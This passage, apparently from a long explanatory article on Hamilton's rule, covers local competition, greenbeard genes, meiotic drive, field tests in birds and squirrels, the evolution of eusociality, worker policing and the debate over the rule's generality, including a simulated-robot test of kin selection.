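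In a version of his model, a very large population lives in patches with room for five breeders each. Each breeder produces many young that carry its allele. Nine in ten young stay in their patch, and the rest move to other patches at random. The adults then die, and the young compete for the five places in each patch. As before, helping a neighbour has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3.

Two neighbours can be related only if both were born in the patch, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two young from the same patch may share a parent or have different parents that were themselves related, and their average relatedness is 0.568. Relatedness between neighbours is therefore 0.81 × 0.568 = 0.46. This makes *rb* 1.38, more than the cost of 1, so altruism seems bound to spread.

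However, the patch still has only five places, so an extra youngster that wins one takes it from another. The extra youngster stays in the patch with probability 0.9, and the one it displaces was born there with probability 0.9. If both are true, the average relatedness between them is again 0.568. For each extra offspring, the altruist's relatives therefore lose the equivalent of 0.46 offspring, the same figure as before.

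| Effect of one altruistic act | Offspring | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altruist has one fewer | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Its neighbour has three more | +3 | 0.46 | +1.38 |
| The three extra young displace local kin | −3 | 0.46 | −1.38 |
| The altruist's missing offspring leaves room for local kin | +1 | 0.46 | +0.46 |
| **Net effect** | | | **−0.54** |

The benefit cancels whatever its size, because the same number multiplies it in the second and third rows. Making the young stay at home more often does not favour altruism either, because it raises relatedness between neighbours and competition between relatives by the same amount. In general the net effect is −*c*(1 − *r*), which is negative unless neighbours are clones. Helping the whole patch can still spread if enough of the benefit returns to the helper to cover its cost, but it is then mutual benefit rather than altruism.

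Several changes to the model restore altruism, all by making neighbours more closely related than the competitors that their extra young displace.

- **Room to grow.** If some of the extra young find vacant places, they displace nobody. In the example, with relatedness unchanged, the net effect becomes slightly positive once six in ten of the extra young that stay at home find such places.
- **Overlapping generations.** A breeder that survives to the next year already has its place, so it and a new breeder can be related if only the new one stayed at home. This raises relatedness between neighbours more than it raises competition between their young. The effect can be small: if half the breeders survive each year, altruism with a cost of 1 still needs a benefit of nearly 12.
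- **Moving in groups.** When relatives leave together, as honeybees do in a swarm, they can go on helping one another while competing with strangers for the new site.
- **Recognition within the patch.** An altruist that picks out its closest kin gives them the benefit, while more distant neighbours bear part of the competition.

Given Taylor's result, the scale of competition needs to be measured in each species. In long-tailed tits it appears to be wide. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, judged that helpers lose little or nothing through later competition with the young they feed. The birds defend no territories, nearly all of them find mates each year, and adult survival depends only very weakly on how many other birds there are.

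### Greenbeards

In 1964 Hamilton imagined a gene that could direct help to its own carriers even if they were not kin. The gene would give its carriers a visible mark, make them able to recognise the mark in others, and make them help anyone who had it. Dawkins later used a green beard as an example of such a mark. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, the thought experiment is meant to show that the spread of an allele for helping depends on relatedness at the gene that causes the behaviour. Relatedness across the rest of the genome matters only because it is usually a good guide to relatedness at that gene.

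Suppose 10% of a population of strangers carry a greenbeard allele, and each carrier helps one other carrier at the usual cost of 1 offspring and benefit of 3. Carriers then leave an average of 10 − 1 + 3 = 12 offspring, and everyone else leaves 10. Relatedness at this gene is 1, because every recipient carries it, so the allele spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Its frequency rises from 10% to about 11.8% in one generation.

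Greenbeards are vulnerable to mutants that have the beard but don't help. Such a "falsebeard" receives as much help as a true greenbeard but loses no offspring by helping, so it leaves 13 offspring while falsebeards are rare. As falsebeards spread, each bearded individual receives less help, but a falsebeard always leaves one more offspring than a true greenbeard. Eventually, there may be many bearded individuals but no helpers. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* gives this as the reason biologists expect greenbeards to be rare: a single gene, or a set of genes that parents nearly always pass on together, has to produce both the mark and the help.

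Hamilton thought that "something like a supergene" might be necessary. One of the best-known cases fits his guess. Colonies of the red fire ant *Solenopsis invicta* have either one egg-laying queen or several, depending on a stretch of chromosome that biologists first identified by one of its genes, *Gp-9*. The version found only in colonies with several queens is a supergene, a block of linked genes that an ant normally inherits as a unit. In *Developmental bias of body size and caste*, Zeng, Eidson and colleagues (2026) report that it contains more than 500 genes, held together partly by three inversions. These are segments that are reversed compared with the other version, so they rarely exchange genes with it.

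Fire ant queens with the supergene have a chemical signal that other queens lack. Hettesheimer, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta* that when a queen without the supergene enters a colony with several queens, workers attack and kill her, and most of the attackers carry the supergene. As a result, only queens that carry the supergene reproduce in the colony. The supergene is therefore a greenbeard that works by harming non-carriers, and it is better evidence that genes can favour their own carriers than that such genes produce altruism.

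Most evidence for greenbeard genes that cause helping comes from microbes. When the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* runs out of food, its single cells gather into a small stalked structure. About 80% become spores, and the other 20% die forming the stalk, which helps the spores disperse. The gene *csA* makes a protein that sticks cells together and draws them into the gathering. Cells with the gene cooperate, while cells without it can cheat. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, call *csA* an imperfect greenbeard. The gene does not vary between strains, so its protein cannot be a distinctive mark that separates one kind of cell from another.

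A better candidate for a greenbeard is a pair of neighbouring genes that vary greatly between strains. *tgrC1* makes a surface protein that acts as the mark, and *tgrB1* makes the receptor that recognises a matching one. In mixtures of normal cells and mutants whose receptor was always active, the mutants tended to go to the stalk region, and the normal cells made about 24% more spores than they did alone. Mutants without a working receptor instead made over seven times as many spores in the mixture as they did alone, while their normal partners made 24% fewer. These mutants cheated only on partners with the same version of *tgrC1*, as the greenbeard idea predicts.

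Two details weaken the claim of altruism. The always-active mutants did not make significantly fewer spores in the mixture, so the experiment showed that their partners benefited but did not clearly show that the mutants themselves lost out. The activating mutations also did not match any variant known in nature. The cheats would do badly once they had few normal cells to exploit, because fewer than 3% of their cells became spores when they were on their own.

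The brewer's yeast gene *FLO1* makes a surface protein that causes cells to clump together, which protects them from stresses. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, tested *gsf2*, a fission yeast gene with a similar effect. In ordinary conditions, cells with the gene switched on grew more slowly than cells without it, but they survived better in acid. In an equal mixture of the two, carriers made up more than 80% of the clumped cells after 36 hours and less than 20% of the free-floating ones.

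A sticky protein avoids part of the falsebeard problem because its stickiness serves as mark, recognition and help, so a cell cannot easily keep the mark and stop helping. Some cells without *gsf2* still entered the clumps, and their presence lowered the number of carriers. But clumping limited the non-carriers. When Wu and Han started with one non-carrier to every 100 carriers, the non-carriers' share stayed at about 1% in ordinary conditions and fell in acid.

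### Conflict within one genome

A greenbeard that helps strangers benefits its own copies but harms nearly all the other genes in the helper's body. The recipient carries the greenbeard, but it is no more likely than anyone else to carry the helper's alleles of other genes. Suppose a mutation elsewhere in the genome stops a bearded individual from helping. That individual keeps its beard, still receives help and leaves 13 offspring instead of 12, like a falsebeard. Selection therefore favours a mutation that works against the greenbeard.

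The same conflict occurs in meiotic drive, in which an allele called a driver gets into more than the usual half of its carrier's offspring. Some drivers act while the egg is forming, and others destroy sperm that lack them.

Suppose a male would normally leave 10 offspring, but he carries one copy of a driver that destroys many of the sperm that lack it. He now leaves eight offspring, and seven of them inherit the driver, compared with five under fair inheritance. The allele on the partner chromosome loses most, because only one offspring inherits it. Alleles on the other chromosomes still go to half the offspring, but that is now four instead of five. A mutation on any of those other chromosomes that disarmed the driver would restore the male's fertility and so be inherited by five offspring instead of four.

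Most of the genome tends to suppress driver genes because only the driver and the genes close enough to be inherited with it gain from the distortion. Any gene elsewhere can spread by stopping it, and there are far more of these genes in which a suppressing mutation could arise. Drivers also tend to accumulate harmful mutations, which strengthens selection on the rest of the genome to suppress them.

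The fire ant supergene may be an example of a partly suppressed driver. In *Unexpected patterns of segregation distortion at a selfish supergene*, Ross and Shoemaker (2018) tested 3,512 embryos from 101 queens, each with one copy of the supergene. Inheritance departed from half and half in three to five times as many families as expected by chance. But the ordinary version of the chromosome was over-represented about as often as the supergene, so the supergene had no consistent advantage overall. They concluded that suppressors had offset the driver's advantage, though they inferred the suppressors from this pattern and did not identify them.

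The supergene still gains an advantage later in development. Hettesheimer and colleagues found it in more than 83% of fertile males in colonies with several queens, when fair inheritance would give 50%. Workers did not selectively kill males without it, and the imbalance was already present in pupae, so it must arise before that stage. The supergene spreads this way even though males with it are smaller and produce less sperm, and queens with two copies die before they reproduce.

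Help to relatives rarely creates this kind of conflict between genes. Full siblings are related by one half at almost every gene, so help that satisfies Hamilton's rule for one gene satisfies it for nearly all of them. A mutation that stopped the help would decline. Kin altruism can therefore persist without the close linkage that a greenbeard needs, and selection can build it up through changes in many genes.

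## Tests of Hamilton's rule in animals and in simulated robots

Biologists can now measure relatedness fairly easily from DNA, but costs and benefits remain hard to estimate in the wild. Many studies therefore show only that animals help close relatives more than distant ones. This agrees with Hamilton's rule but does not show that *rb* exceeds *c*. Fewer studies estimate all three quantities.

### Altruism in simulated robots

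Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the measurement problem by simulating a population in which they set the relatedness, cost and benefit. Groups of eight small wheeled robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A neural network, made of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, controlled each robot. The 33 connection strengths were the robot's genes, and they determined how it moved and whether it shared the food it delivered.

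A robot that kept an item earned a reward of *c*. If it shared the item, it earned nothing and the other seven robots divided a reward of *b* equally. When *b* was twice *c*, for example, a robot gave up one point by sharing and the others gained two in total.

Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups of eight. A robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its points, including those it received from others. Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by varying the number of clones in each group. Groups of eight clones had a relatedness of 1, groups of seven clones and one unrelated robot had an average of 0.75, and groups of eight robots picked at random had 0. They combined five values of *r* with five values of *c*/*b* and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

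The robots began with random genes and shared about half the items they delivered. Sharing rose to a high level in every combination where *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and it fell almost to zero where *r* was smaller. Where the two were equal, selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping, and average sharing stayed near one half, although drift made individual populations differ widely.

The simulation never multiplied a robot's points by relatedness, so this result was not built into its scoring. Relatedness mattered only because it affected who received the shared rewards. The robots also violated the assumptions, which biologists often make when they apply the rule, that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. When Waibel and colleagues mutated one gene in each of several thousand evolved robots, more than 40% of the mutations changed the number of collected items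 by over a quarter. Nearly 60% of mutations had a different effect when the robot also carried another mutation.

However, the payoffs were additive by construction, so a robot's loss from sharing an item and the total benefit it provided did not depend on how many other robots shared. In nature, two helpers may achieve more than twice as much as one, or hardly more than one. The experiment could not test whether the rule fails in such cases. The robots also competed for places in the next generation with the whole population rather than with their own group, so the experiment excluded the local competition that cancels the benefit of helping in Taylor's model.

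### The costs and benefits of helping in long-tailed tits

Hatchwell and colleagues estimated all three quantities for long-tailed tits near Sheffield, where birds that lose their own brood may help feed another pair's. They had followed about 100 breeding adults a year since 1994, nearly all identifiable by coloured rings. Few long-tailed tits live beyond two or three years, so researchers can soon collect complete life histories.

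They measured success by counting male recruits, meaning sons that survive to breed in the population the following year. They didn't count daughters because most young females leave the area in their first winter, and an observer could easily mistake a bird that had left for one that had died.

Each additional helper raised a male fledgling's chance of becoming a recruit by 6.2 percentage points. Helpers also let the father work less, which raised his chance of surviving to the next breeding season by about five percentage points per helper. Helping lowered the helper's own chance of survival by an estimated 23 percentage points. A surviving male produces on average 0.26 male recruits the next year.

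| Effect of one helper | Male recruits | Relatedness to helper | Weighted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the helped brood survive | 8.9 fledglings × 0.53 male × 0.062 = 0.292 | 0.16 | +0.0467 |
| The father is likelier to breed again | 0.05 × 0.26 × 0.48 = 0.0062 | 0.20 | +0.0012 |
| The helper is less likely to breed again | 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.0598 | 0.48 | −0.0287 |
| **Net effect** | | | **+0.0192** |

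A male's relatedness to the young in his own nest is 0.48, slightly below one half because other males father a few of them. The total benefit of 0.0479 exceeds the cost of 0.0287 by about 67%, so the average helper satisfies Hamilton's rule.

The survival cost is the least direct of these estimates. Failed breeders that helped had a 56% chance of surviving to the next season, compared with 24% for those that had a relative to help but did not. Hatchwell and colleagues argue that the birds that did not help were already in poorer condition, since they had also started breeding later, so the difference may not mean that helping improves survival.

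They therefore used a third group, the failed breeders that had no relative with an active nest. These birds had a 56% chance of survival, the same as the helpers. Among birds that had the chance to help, 42% had declined. If 42% of the third group were also weak birds with a 24% chance of survival, the stronger 58% must have had a 79% chance for the group to average 56%. The 23-point difference between 79% and the helpers' 56% is the estimated cost of helping.

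The 79% is an estimate that assumes the third group had the same mix of strong and weak birds as the others. Some independent evidence supports the size of the cost. A male helper makes 2.45 times as many feeding trips as a helped father saves, and the helper's estimated loss of survival is 2.56 times the father's gain.

The estimated cost could be quite wrong and *rb* would still exceed *c*. With the other figures unchanged, this would hold until the loss of survival reached about 38 percentage points, which would mean that 94% of strong birds that did not help survived. But the claim that helping is altruistic depends entirely on the inferred cost. If helping did not reduce survival, helpers would lose nothing, because Hatchwell and colleagues also found that they gave up no chance to breed. In 18 years of records, males that became helpers stopped trying to nest again at the same point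 in the season as males that did not.

Uncertainty about the benefit is a greater threat to the result. The 95% confidence interval for the extra male recruits runs from 0.11 to 0.53. At the lower end, the weighted benefit would be about 0.019, which is less than the cost. The estimate also comes from comparing nests that happened to have different numbers of helpers. If nests with better prospects attracted more helpers, the estimate would be too high.

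Helpers' average relatedness to the brood is only 0.16 because many of them feed unrelated young. These birds lose fitness by helping and gain none through kin. This is consistent with kin selection, because selection acts on the tendency to help across all the occasions when birds follow it. If three in ten helpers were unrelated to the brood, the other seven would need an average relatedness of 0.23 to give the overall average of 0.16.

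Helping can also be a bird's only source of genetic success. In an earlier study of 228 tits that survived to breed, only 70 added recruits to the population, either as parents or as helpers. Fifteen of those 70 did so only by helping.

In the rifleman, a small New Zealand bird, helpers often feed their younger siblings. Preston, Briskie and Hatchwell found that this help makes the fledglings more likely to survive to breeding age (*Adult helpers increase the recruitment of closely related offspring*, 2016).

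### Adoption by red squirrels

North American red squirrels live alone and defend their territories all year, so a female that helps cannot be gaining from a larger group. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, looked for nursing mothers that raised another female's offspring alongside or instead of their own. They found five cases in 19 years of Yukon records covering 2,230 litters.

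All five females adopted a relative. Each orphan had between two and four nursing females nearby, only one of which was known to be kin. If females had adopted without regard to kinship, the chance that all five adopters would be relatives would have been about 1%. In another 29 cases, a mother died and a nursing female lived nearby but did not adopt the litter. Only two of those litters had a relative nearby.

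Gorrell and colleagues estimated the cost of adoption from the lower survival of young squirrels in larger litters. One female who already had four young adopted an orphan related to her by 0.368. In their model, the adopted orphan had about a 21% chance of surviving to spring, a benefit of 0.078 after weighting by relatedness. The lower survival of her own four young was a cost of 0.070, also weighted by relatedness, so the net gain was 0.008.

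The calculation favoured adoption in all five cases and opposed it in the two cases where a relative did not adopt. Females never took a second orphan either, which in most cases would have reduced their inclusive fitness. But the five adoptions are weaker evidence than this agreement suggests:

- Two of the females had just lost their own litters. They had no young to harm, so the estimated cost was zero and any positive relatedness was enough.
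- In two other cases, the benefit exceeded the cost by only 0.0002. A small error in either estimate would reverse the result.
- In the remaining case, described above, the relatedness of 0.368 came from genetic markers and had a standard error of 0.158. The family tree gave a minimum of 0.25, at which the same calculation gives a net loss of about 0.017.

The family tree followed only mothers, so it could miss relatives on the father's side, including those of the two females that did not adopt. Gorrell and colleagues assigned these females the minimum relatedness of 0.125, but adoption would have been worthwhile for them at 0.25. The evidence that females preferred kin is therefore stronger than the evidence that they adopted exactly when *rb* exceeded *c*.

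How a female identifies an orphan as kin is also unclear. Gorrell and colleagues suggested that she recognises its mother before the mother dies. Red squirrels announce their territories with a rattling call, but Shonfield and colleagues (2017) found that they did not respond differently to recorded rattles from kin and non-kin. Their ability to tell kin from non-kin may depend on the situation.

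Adoption alone is not evidence of kin selection. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* reports that mothers in one wild population adopted about 3% of young, compared with 0.2% in the squirrels. The mothers were not closely related to the young they adopted, and adoption did not improve the young's survival. They probably adopted because they failed to recognise their own offspring.

### How often the rule holds in the wild

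Bourke (2014) reviewed studies of all kinds of animals in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* and found only 12 studies of wild populations with the genetic and breeding data needed for an explicit test. He did not claim the list was complete, and he left out rare behaviour such as the squirrels' adoptions. In ten of the studies, the behaviour was altruistic because it reduced the animals' own reproduction.

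| Result among the ten cases of altruism | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit exceeded cost | 5 | Male wild turkeys help a related male attract mates |
| Benefit exceeded cost only in some years or group sizes | 3 | Female paper wasps join a relative's new nest |
| Benefit equalled cost | 1 | Females of another paper wasp join a nest |
| Cost exceeded benefit | 1 | Workers of a sweat bee stay to help the queen |

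In the other two studies, the behaviour cost nothing and benefited relatives. Tiger salamander larvae, for example, sometimes eat other larvae but avoid eating their kin.

The mixed results show how circumstances change the costs and benefits of helping while relatedness stays much the same. In one paper wasp species, females that joined a relative gained inclusive fitness in groups of two or three but not in larger ones. Even this advantage disappeared in a drought year, when shared nests produced fewer young. In a carpenter bee species, a female that guarded a shared nest gained only in the year when other bees often took over unguarded nests. The rule clearly failed in the sweat bee, whose workers would have done better by nesting alone. The researchers suggested that queens manipulate workers into helping.

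Ten studies cannot show how often altruism satisfies the rule in nature, because biologists choose species in which they expect to find altruism and may be less likely to publish results that violate the rule. The calculations also generally assume that costs and benefits are additive, as they were for the robots. Critics argue that such studies do not test Hamilton's rule, and researchers still disputed the rule's generality when van Veelen (2025) published *The general version of Hamilton's rule*.

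Field studies estimate whether helping currently satisfies Hamilton's rule, but unlike the robot experiment, they do not track whether helping spreads or declines. Bourke notes that, for insects whose females can either help or nest alone, nobody had yet shown that helping becomes more common when the rule is satisfied and less common when it is not.

McGlothlin, Wolf and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications*, likewise complained that biologists had focused almost entirely on relatedness and had rarely measured selection on altruistic traits in the wild. They recommended measuring the altruism of each animal and its partners, then using regression to separate their effects on the animal's fitness. The effect of the animal's own altruism estimates the cost, and the effect of its partners' altruism estimates the benefit.

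### Haplodiploidy and the three-quarters sister

Hamilton suggested in 1964 that an unusual form of inheritance, called haplodiploidy, might explain why sterile workers are so common among ants, bees and wasps. In these insects, females develop from fertilised eggs and have two copies of each gene, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one.

A male has only one copy of each gene, so all his daughters inherit the same genes from him. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they get from their father, which make up half their total, and on average half the genes they get from their mother. Their relatedness is ½ + ¼ = ¾. A female is related to her own daughter by only ½, so it seems she should prefer raising a sister to raising a daughter.

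The haplodiploidy hypothesis was inadequate because workers also raise brothers. A brother has no father, so he carries none of the genes his sister inherited from her father. He has an even chance of carrying each gene she inherited from their mother, which gives a relatedness of ¼. If a colony raises equal numbers of each sex, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is (¾ + ¼)/2 = ½, the same as her relatedness to her own offspring.

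Workers could recover some advantage by raising mostly sisters. But if every colony did this, males would become scarce and each male would father more young on average. A brother would then contribute more to a worker's inclusive fitness, which would cancel the advantage of raising sisters.

The hypothesis also does not explain social life in other animals. Both sexes carry two copies of each gene in termites, which have sterile workers, and in the mole-rats that live in colonies with few breeders. Many haplodiploid wasps and bees are solitary.

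### Monogamy and the origin of workers

A worker's relatedness to her siblings also depends on how many males her mother mates with. Sisters with different fathers share genes only through their mother and are related by ¼. The table assumes that each mate fathers the same number of daughters and that the colony raises equal numbers of each sex.

| Queen's mates | Average relatedness to sisters | Relatedness to brothers | Average for siblings | Siblings needed to replace one offspring |
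|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 1.82 |

In eusocial societies, some members rear the young of others instead of breeding. When a queen mates with one male for life, a daughter gains as much from an extra sibling as from an offspring of her own. She then does better by staying at home if she can raise even slightly more siblings there than she could raise offspring alone. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, argues that permanently sterile workers evolved only in families of this kind. The argument applies equally to termites, since full siblings in species with ordinary inheritance are also related by ½.

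Honeybee queens now mate with many males, which lowers relatedness within their colonies, and relatedness is also low in some colonies of other species. The American biologist E. O. Wilson cited such colonies when he proposed that insects first formed societies because group members left more offspring than solitary insects, whether or not the members were kin. On his view, high relatedness resulted from group life and did not cause it.

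Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, tested the two views by inferring how the first social species mated. They collected records of female mating for 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants, placed the species on an evolutionary tree, and calculated which ancestral mating habits would best account for those of the living species. Eusociality evolved nine separate times in these insects, and the researchers had data on eight of the lineages. The inferred ancestor mated with a single male in all eight.

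Mating with many males evolved later, and only in species whose workers had already lost the ability to mate and start their own colonies. This order makes sense under kin selection, because such workers could no longer respond to lower relatedness by leaving to breed.

There is strong evidence that multiple mating came late, but weaker evidence about what caused eusociality. Hughes and colleagues could not determine whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved along with it. Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* reported a further objection from Wilson, that the team had no data on many lineages that never became social. If nearly all solitary wasps and bees also mate once, finding single mating at the origin of eusociality would not show that single mating made eusociality more likely.

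Studies of birds and mammals answer part of this objection because they compare species that breed cooperatively with species that do not. Bourke reviewed nearly 20 comparative studies of social evolution, including analyses in which cooperative breeding arose more readily in lineages whose females mated with fewer males. The pattern has exceptions, such as one group of aphids in which clones mix in both social and non-social species, so the highest relatedness within groups does not predict which species evolve soldiers or other helpers.

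### Worker policing

Relatedness explains why workers might evolve, but it does not fully explain why so few of them now lay eggs. Workers in many species cannot mate but can still lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own sons, 3/8 to another worker's sons and 1/4 to the queen's sons. Every worker would therefore gain by replacing one of the queen's sons with her own, if this did not reduce the colony's output.

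When a worker lays eggs, other workers often eat them or attack her. Biologists call this worker policing. The number of males the queen mates with affects whether selection favours it. If the queen has ten mates, a worker's average relatedness is only 0.15 to other workers' sons, compared with 0.25 to the queen's sons, so she gains by eating another worker's egg and letting the queen's develop. If the queen has only one mate, the worker would gain more by letting the other worker's son develop.

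Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared policing in the honeybee and several wasp species. A smaller proportion of workers laid eggs in species that destroyed workers' eggs more effectively. Contrary to what we might expect, workers laid eggs more often in species whose colony members were more closely related, as Milius reported in *Tough policing deters cheating in insects*.

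This fits Hamilton's rule once we include the effect of policing in the cost. If nestmates eat nine out of ten eggs laid by workers, a worker that refrains from laying gives up only a tenth of the sons she could have had, so she can do more for her inclusive fitness by working. In a closely related colony, other workers have less reason to police, so an egg is more likely to survive and a worker gives up more by refraining. The altruism is enforced in the sense that most workers would lay if their eggs were safe.

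The comparison covered only about ten species, and the queen's number of mates affects both relatedness and policing, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Kinship also cannot fully explain policing, according to an analysis described in Science News' *Policing egg laying in insect colonies*. Another likely reason is that workers that lay eggs do less work. Destroying their eggs can benefit the other workers by keeping the colony productive, even when those workers are more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's.

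## The dispute over how general Hamilton's rule is

Some biologists have claimed that Hamilton's rule always holds, and others that it almost never does. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of cost and benefit. The definitions give the same result when costs and benefits add together, as in the derivations above, but can differ when the effect of helping depends on what the recipient does.

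### Altruists who achieve more together

Two animals that defend a nest together may achieve more than twice what one could alone. To include this in the model, suppose that when two altruists meet, each gains *d* offspring on top of the usual benefit. The table shows the number of offspring an individual leaves if the baseline is 10, *c* = 1, *b* = 2 and *d* = 1.

| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is not an altruist |
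|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 10 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 12 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| **Non-altruist** | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 |

As before, an altruist's partner is also an altruist with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. Only altruists can receive the extra gain, so it raises their average advantage by *d* times this probability. Altruism therefore spreads when

*rb* − *c* + *d*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] > 0.

If relatedness is 0.25, *rb* − *c* is −0.5 and the last term is 0.25 + 0.75*p*. The total is positive only if altruists make up more than a third of the population. At a frequency of 10%, altruists average 9.975 offspring and non-altruists 10.15, so altruism declines. At 50%, altruists average 10.875 and non-altruists 10.75, so it spreads.

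Fixed values of *r*, *b* and *c* cannot express this result, because they give *rb* − *c* the same sign at every frequency.

The extra effect can also be negative. In Birch's example, an animal's alarm call reveals its position to nearby predators, so it benefits less from others' calls. Altruism may then spread when rare and decline when common, so both types persist. For instance, with *r* = 0.5, *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = −0.8, the population settles at 25% altruists.

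### Two definitions of cost and benefit

One way to define cost and benefit is to imagine changing one individual's behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. The cost is that individual's resulting loss, and the benefit is its partner's gain. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?*, calls this the counterfactual method.

In the first example, an individual that helps a non-altruistic partner loses one offspring and gives its partner two. If the partner is also an altruist, the extra gain cancels the helper's loss, and the partner gains three. A fraction *p* of individuals have an altruistic partner, so the average cost is 1 − *p* and the average benefit is 2 + *p*.

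Hamilton's rule can fail with these averages. It predicts that altruism will spread above a frequency of 40%, but altruism spreads above 33.3%. At 36%, for example, *rb* (0.59) is less than *c* (0.64), yet altruism is spreading. The rule fails because altruists are more likely than the average individual to have altruistic partners, so they receive the extra gain more often than the population average.

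A field biologist would be unlikely to observe this failure, because altruism that is spreading at a frequency of 36% will soon pass 40%, where the rule is correct again. Van Veelen shows that lasting failures are possible when altruists gain less from each other's help. In the population that settles at 25% altruists, the average benefit is 2.8 and the average cost is 1.2. Since *rb* is 1.4, which is more than the cost, the rule predicts that altruism will spread, but its frequency no longer changes.

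The regression method, which resembles the one that McGlothlin and colleagues recommended for field data, instead finds the equation of the form

*w* = constant − *cg* + *bg*′

that fits individuals' numbers of offspring with the smallest total squared error. As before, *g* and *g*′ are the genetic values of the individual and its partner. The cost and benefit are whatever values of *c* and *b* give the best fit. With these values, Hamilton's rule always gives the right direction of selection, however the individuals affect one another's fitness.

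In the first example, the best-fitting values are *c* = 0.8 − 0.6*p* and *b* = 2.2 + 0.6*p*.

| Frequency of altruists | *c* | *b* | *rb* | Altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 | 2.26 | 0.565 | declines |
| 33.3% | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.600 | stays the same |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.625 | spreads |
| 90% | 0.26 | 2.74 | 0.685 | spreads |

The effects of helping are the same in every row. The values of *c* and *b* change because the equation has no term for the extra gain, so the best fit divides that gain between the other two terms. The amount to divide depends on how many pairs consist of two altruists.

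These values also differ from the average effects of helping. At a frequency of 10%, the average cost is 0.9 and the average benefit is 2.1, compared with 0.74 and 2.26 in the table. The British biologist Alan Grafen argued in 1985 that if cost and benefit are defined as average effects, the rule needs no separate term for the extra gain. Van Veelen (2024), in *The generalized version of Hamilton's rule*, rejects this argument because the rule does not generally work with average effects.

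### The controversy of 2010

In 2010 E. O. Wilson and the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita published a critique of inclusive fitness theory in *Nature*, claiming that Hamilton's rule almost never holds. The best case for their view starts from the ordinary meaning of cost and benefit, as effects of behaviour. Inclusive fitness theory requires these effects to be additive, so that the total is the sum of each animal's separate contribution. There is little reason to expect this in nature, because when animals help each other, one animal's behaviour often changes what another's can achieve.

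The following year, 137 biologists signed a reply in the same journal arguing that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". The best case for this view uses the regression method, under which Hamilton's rule has no exceptions. Each claim is therefore defensible under its own definition of the rule, although "almost never" is too strong even under the critics' definition. In the first example, the counterfactual version of the rule gives the wrong direction only at frequencies between 33.3% and 40%.

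Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Wilson criticised the regression version in 2013. As Birch recounts their argument, the rule is always right only because it describes the same change in two ways. A biologist needs to know every individual's genes, partners and number of offspring to calculate the exact regression values, and could use the same information to work out the change in allele frequency without the rule. Birch compares this to saying that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. The state-by-state results add up to the national result but do not predict it.

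Allen and colleagues also argued that the regression values need not reflect causes. They imagined a "hanger-on" trait that makes its carriers seek out individuals with high fitness. The carriers' partners are fitter than average, so the regression gives a positive benefit, even though the carriers do nothing for their partners.

### Birch's proposed settlement

Birch accepts that the regression version cannot make predictions or identify causes by itself, but he thinks it is still useful for classifying explanations. If a behaviour reduces the actor's lifetime fitness and still spreads by selection, *rb* must be positive, so a biologist should look for a cause of relatedness, such as kin recognition or limited movement from the birthplace. If the behaviour has a negative cost, the biologist can look for a benefit to the actor instead. Relatedness and a benefit to the actor can also both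 contribute. If *rb* does not exceed *c*, any increase in the behaviour must have some cause other than differences in fitness between individuals, such as chance or meiotic drive.

The hanger-on example does not refute this claim, which is weaker than saying that the rule explains social behaviour. In that example *rb* equals *c*, so the rule correctly implies that selection does not favour the trait. But the classification only lists possible explanations, and biologists still need a causal model to choose between them.

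Birch also argues that the critics' examples matter less when evolution proceeds in small steps. Suppose every animal in the first example helps with probability *q*, and a mutant helps with probability *q* + 0.01. The cost and benefit of the mutant's extra help are each proportional to 0.01. When two mutants meet, the combination of their extra help has a further effect, but it is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore.

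Any extra help an animal gives coincides with help from its partner with probability *q*. Each unit of extra help therefore has a cost of 1 − *q* and a benefit of 2 + *q*. Hamilton's rule gives 0.25(2 + *q*) > 1 − *q*, so selection favours more helping when animals already help more than 40% of the time. Here *b* and *c* are real effects of behaviour, though they vary with how much the population helps. The rule correctly predicts the direction of selection except within a negligible distance of the threshold.

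The critics thought this assumption of small differences was introduced only to save the theory. Birch replies that Hamilton had independent reasons for it. Hamilton followed Fisher, who thought complex adaptations built up through many mutations of small effect. Fisher compared a mutation to turning the focusing knob of a microscope at random. A tiny turn has an even chance of improving the focus, while a large one will probably overshoot even if it is in the right direction. The geneticist H. Allen Orr later showed that larger mutations may contribute more in the early stages of adaptation, when a population is far from the best form.

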